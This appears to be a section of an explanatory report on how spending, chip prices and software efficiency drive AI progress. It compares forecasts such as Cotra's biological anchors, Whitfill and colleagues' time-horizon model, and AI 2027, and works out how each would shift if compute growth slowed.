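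Training can also slow for reasons other than spending. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published proposals to slow the development of the most advanced models. In late 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, for safety reasons, according to Világgazdaság. At the trend of fivefold growth a year, training compute increases by about 20% in six weeks. Anthropic can use the chips for customers or other research in the meantime, so the delay need not reduce its spending on compute.

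## How forecasts of AI progress use these drivers

A slowdown in spending would delay AI progress far more in some forecasts than in others. Most forecasters project effective compute from spending, chip prices and software progress, then estimate how much of it a given capability needs. They disagree about how fast each driver will change and whether software can keep improving if compute stops growing.

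### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the best-known early forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated how much compute it would take, using the methods of 2020, to train "transformative" AI, meaning a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then projected when a developer could afford that much compute.

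Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra took estimates from biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's summary of her report gives these values:

| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what a human brain computes by the age of 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
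| Brain-sized neural network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: all the computing nervous systems have ever done | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are too low. The three neural network anchors differ in how much experience a model needs before its developers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This takes seconds or minutes for short tasks and can take years for long ones.

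For the second part, Cotra projected effective compute from the cost of the largest training run, FLOP per dollar and software progress since 2020.

*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the values Cotra used. FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold gain. Better software halves the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a total reduction of between 10-fold and 100,000-fold. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, capped at 1% of the largest economy's yearly output.

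Cotra thought chip prices could fall 144-fold in about 20 years through several gains that multiply: 3-fold from better transistors, 6-fold from chips designed for neural networks, and 2-fold from each of three economic effects, such as spreading a chip's design cost over a longer production run. She did not rely on Moore's law for this fall, and better transistors supply only 22% of it on a log scale.

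These assumptions gave an 8% chance that a developer could afford transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra chose 2050 as her median. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

### How Cotra's inputs compare with what happened

Cotra was roughly right about money and prices but far too pessimistic about software.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | Roughly $400 million by July 2026 |
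| FLOP per dollar | 1.3× a year | About 1.5× a year (2023–2025) |
| Software progress | 1.3–1.4× a year | About 3–10× a year |

The $400 million is about ten times the cost of GPT-4's final run, in line with Poleg's chart.

A simplified version of the model shows how much the software error matters. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the anchor with the most weight needs 3 × 10³⁴, about 100 billion times as much. Cotra's three yearly rates together make effective compute grow 2.4-fold a year (1.32 × 1.41 × 1.3), so it reaches the anchor after 29 years, in 2049, close to her median. If software improves 3-fold a year and the other rates stay the same, the date moves to 2035.

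*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses Epoch AI's figures to estimate that effective compute actually grew 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in training compute with 3-fold software progress. At that rate, the same calculation gives early 2031. The date moves by 18 years, and correcting software progress alone accounts for 14 of them. The retrospective says Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. That doesn't match her inputs from 2025 onwards, though she expected faster growth before then. The figure may be a mix-up with the growth in actual training compute.

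Cotra based her software estimate mainly on the 16-month halving time from OpenAI's AlexNet study. She lengthened that halving time because she thought researchers would find it easier to improve on a narrow benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI. With the unadjusted figure, the example gives 2042 instead of 2049. She also wrote that she spent less time on this input than on the other main parts of the model.

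Some critics noticed the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that a complicated-looking model can depend almost entirely on one or two poorly supported numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation company Apollo Research, objected that Cotra made the model overconfident by treating price and software trends as single fixed values instead of ranges. Even with the ranges she did use, the model gave a chance of less than 10% to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

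### Forecasting time horizons from compute

Cotra's formula treats software as a separate trend that continues whatever happens to spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make software depend on compute instead. They forecast METR's time horizons with two equations. The first turns effective compute into capability:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is software efficiency, and F is a function whose shape they leave open at first. The second equation describes how research improves software:

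dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate at which software efficiency rises, and E is the compute used for experiments. The constants λ and β are positive. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means each further improvement is harder to find.

Dividing the second equation by A shows what drives percentage growth:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If E stays fixed, software growth slows as A rises, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. If E grows at a steady rate, its growth eventually balances the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, and software grows at λ/β times the rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, with compute growing as fast as it has been, software gets halfway to this balance within months.

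They then assume that training compute and experimental compute both grow in line with a developer's total research compute. Combining the equations gives

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

where γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute. Horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must also have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of compute, and halving one halves the other.

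Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and cite a figure of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, ten times the research compute would make the horizon about 7.7 times as long, with a factor of 2.8 from bigger training runs and a factor of 2.7 from better software produced by the extra experiments. If research compute grows fivefold a year, horizons double about every six months, close to the seven months that METR originally measured.

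### The assumption that research runs on experiments

The second equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments limits software research. Under this assumption, neither more people nor AI systems that do research would speed it up. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They chose the assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple.

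An appendix adds human researchers to the model, giving labour two-thirds of the weight and compute one-third. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute still affects training directly and staff numbers have grown much more slowly than compute. Millions of AI researchers would change the result far more, but the appendix covers only human researchers.

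### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, the time horizons of models built with the same methods should form a straight line when plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales. Model families built with different methods should have lines of the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which come in several sizes. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, but also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

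The researchers gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single slope then explained 91% of the variation in the 30 data points. The lines flattened slightly for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the bigger models with too little data for their size. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the share explained to 95%.

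They don't consider this decisive, since it covers only two families and some flattening remains. The test also checks only half of the model, how horizons respond to training compute. It doesn't check the more disputed assumption, that software research depends on experiments. Both families also date from before developers widely trained models to reason at length.

Whitfill and colleagues also used this slope to estimate software progress. They took the measured growth of horizons, subtracted the part that training compute explains, and attributed the rest to software. This gives software progress of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 37.

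### Years of delay from slower spending

To project OpenAI's future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used the company's own spending forecasts up to 2030, which the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

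With the slowdown, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be about seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches the easier ones before the slowdown begins.

A version of the model with falling returns, in which γ declines as compute grows, fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better and gives longer delays. The delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

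The Information's headline put OpenAI's computing bill at $350 billion, but OpenAI has since committed to about $750 billion by the end of the decade. The two figures may not cover the same costs, but if OpenAI can pay, the slowdown could well come later than projected. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as primarily illustrative.

### A worked example

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% reliability. A working month is about 167 hours, so later models need a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings, to reach a one-month horizon. With a doubling every seven months, that takes 24 months. If compute growth halves, then under Whitfill and colleagues' rule each doubling takes 14 months and the total is 47 months.

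If the growth rate of compute halved on a logarithmic scale, compute that grew fivefold a year would instead grow 2.2-fold, the square root of five. The market's forecast for capital spending implies about the same growth in newly added computing capacity in 2027, so the example is not extreme. An individual developer's compute could still grow faster if the developer took a larger share of the world's chips.

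METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. The table repeats the calculation at that pace and adds a slowdown that starts a year later.

| Pace before the slowdown | No slowdown | Compute growth halves now | Compute growth halves in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 24 months | 47 months | 35 months |
| Doubling every 4 months | 14 months | 27 months | 15 months |

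At the faster pace, a slowdown that begins next year delays one-month tasks by only about two months, because AI can almost do them by then. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing, as in the appendix, the figures for a slowdown that begins now would be 43 months in the first row and 25 in the second.

The four-month pace also fits the model poorly. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four requires compute to grow 75% faster on a log scale. Compute that had grown fivefold a year would have to grow nearly 17-fold, and the records of training compute and of OpenAI's total capacity don't suggest such an increase. The retrospective on Cotra's forecast attributes the faster pace, which began around 2024, to models that use more compute while answering. If that is right, horizons depend on something the two equations leave out, and a new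 method could speed up their growth again even while compute growth slows. Horizon growth may still be proportional to compute growth between such changes.

### Multiplying the drivers as separate trends

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, return to Cotra's approach of multiplying separate trends. The paper comes mostly from Google DeepMind and asks how AI might develop after it matches people at most cognitive work. It estimates the yearly growth of effective compute as

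1.5 (cheaper hardware) × 2.5 (more investment) × 3 (better software) = 11.25

The paper rounds this down to a tenfold increase per year, so ten years of the trend would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. According to the paper, each factor is uncertain and the true total could be much larger or smaller. The paper also leaves open how much capability would rise in response.

Even if investment stops growing, Genewein and colleagues expect cheaper hardware and more efficient software to keep cutting the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least 4-fold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Capabilities that only a few companies can afford now would become available to almost anyone, even if frontier models improved no further. But competition could push costs back up. In cyber defence,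 for example, cheaper AI would lead both attackers and defenders to use far more of it.

This result assumes that software keeps improving 3-fold a year after spending stops growing. Whitfill and colleagues' model implies that it would slow. Applied to training, the paper's factors give compute growth of 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75-fold a year while investment rises and 1.5-fold once it stops rising, a 69% fall in the growth rate on a log scale. If software progress slows in proportion, software improves only 1.4-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 2.1-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, and the total gain after ten years is about 1,700-fold instead of 3.4 million-fold. The two forecasts use almost the same growth rates for the recent past, and the whole difference comes from whether software progress depends on growing compute.

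### Forecasts in which AI labour makes up for scarce compute

In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to let AI affect its own inputs. In his version, investors spend more on AI as it becomes useful, and AI takes over a growing share of the research on chips and software. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them. Crossing that gap takes ten years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as the model originally assumed. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the gap takes about four years to cross, not counting any help from AI itself.

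According to the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Davidson's additions moved the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that broadly matches people, from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth rates into the model in 2025, it gave 2030. The faster measured growth moved the date by 13 years, compared with 10 for Davidson's feedback loop.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes two scenarios, one with a software feedback loop and one without. In both, training compute grows 10,000-fold over ten years, or 2.5-fold a year, before reaching limits such as power supply.

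| | Recent rate | Next decade without the loop | Next decade with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Software progress | 3× | 2× | 8× |
| Effective compute | 13.5× | 5× | 20× |

(Yearly averages; the last row is the product of the other two.)

Without the feedback loop in which AI systems do the research, they assume that every tenfold increase in training compute comes with about a 5.4-fold gain in software efficiency, as in the past. This assumption is similar to Whitfill and colleagues' rule, and it means that software progress slows when growth in compute slows. With the loop, software progress can speed up even as growth in compute slows.

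Such a loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the quality of the software, many times in a row. If one generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation then manages only a 1.5-fold gain, progress speeds up briefly and then dies away. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite studies of other kinds of software in which this condition mostly held. They also cite Davidson and others, who put the odds for AI at roughly even.

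They also count the compute available for running AI researchers, which has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Pretraining compute and software together have raised efficiency more than 10-fold a year. Multiplying the two, they conclude that the total amount of research AI can do is growing at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research. This is a strong reason to expect faster progress if research depends mainly on labour, but if it depends mainly on large experiments, most of those AI researchers would have to wait for chips to run them. The evidence on how well labour can replace compute is mixed.

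*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also predicts that AI will take over much of its own development. It forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI better and faster than an AI company's best programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, have since changed their forecasts, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original forecast, has tracked the changes. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In April 2026 they moved their dates earlier, partly because METR's time horizons were doubling every four months, faster than they had assumed.

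In the project's latest model, compute still affects the pace of progress because developers have to train a new AI system before they can benefit from better algorithms. This makes a very sudden acceleration less likely. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate pause, like those that OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed, would delay AI beyond the forecast dates.

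### Slower forecasts

Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027, because developers have used up the easiest gains from reinforcement learning. He thinks this could happen even if spending doesn't stall. In Whitfill and colleagues' terms, he expects γ to fall, and their version with falling returns shows how much that could matter. Progress up to late 2026 doesn't test his prediction, because it came before the slowdown he expects.

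The Forecasting Research Institute collected some of the most cautious forecasts in a 2022 tournament with 89 experts on catastrophic risks and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected compute prices to halve every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5, and spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years. Their software estimate, a halving every 1.6 years, was more optimistic than Cotra's.

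With these inputs, Cotra's median date moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because of slower projected growth in spending. The most aggressive forecast gave a date of about 2065, and the most conservative gave one after 2100.

The spending forecast, however, soon proved too low. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but OpenAI had reportedly finished training GPT-4, at a cost of about $40 million, two months before the tournament ended. The doubling time they forecast also implies a cost of only about $300 million in 2050, which developers had probably passed by mid-2026. Spending could still stop growing, but at a much higher level than the superforecasters expected.

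The superforecasters seem to have doubted the model as well as its inputs. Cotra's model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when run with their numbers, but their median answer was 3.75% when the institute asked them directly. For that question, the institute defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow more than 15% in a year. The superforecasters put the chance of such growth by 2100, from any cause, at 3%, which is inconsistent with their higher figure for 2070. The experts gave a higher chance for 2070, 16%, but their answers were no more consistent.

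Forecasters can accept every trend in effective compute and still expect slow economic change if they think companies will take decades to reorganise around AI or that physical work will hold back the rest of the economy.

### What each forecast implies if a driver stops

The table compares what happens when one or two of the drivers stop. The forecasters published the figures and claims marked "Own", while those marked "Derived" are calculated here from their yearly rates. For Whitfill and colleagues, the calculation starts from a seven-month doubling time. Their rule needs separate rates for investment and hardware, so the calculation uses Genewein and colleagues' rates of 2.5-fold for investment and 1.5-fold for hardware. Rates followed by × show the yearly growth of effective compute.

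| Forecast | All drivers continue | Spending stalls | Chips stop getting cheaper | Only software improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2.4× (derived); median 2050 (own) | 1.7× (derived) | 1.8× (derived) | 1.3× (derived), up to a fixed limit (own) |
| Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs | 2.0× (derived); median about 2090 (own) | 1.8× (derived) | 1.7× (derived) | 1.5× (derived) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Horizon doubles every 7 months (own) | Every 23 months (derived) | Every 10 months (derived) | Growth fades towards zero (derived) |
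| Genewein and colleagues | 10× (own) | 4.5× (derived); a fixed workload gets at least 4 times cheaper each year (own) | 7.5× (derived) | 3× (derived) |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, with the software loop | 20× (derived) | Progress can still accelerate (derived) | Progress can still accelerate (derived) | Progress can still accelerate (own) |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman coder around 2029–2032 as of January 2026, earlier since (own) | Later, with AI labour making up part of the loss (derived) | Later, with AI labour making up part of the loss (derived) | Later still (derived) |
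| Ord | Appreciable slowing from 2027 (own) | Slower still (derived) | Slower still (derived) | Slower still (derived) |
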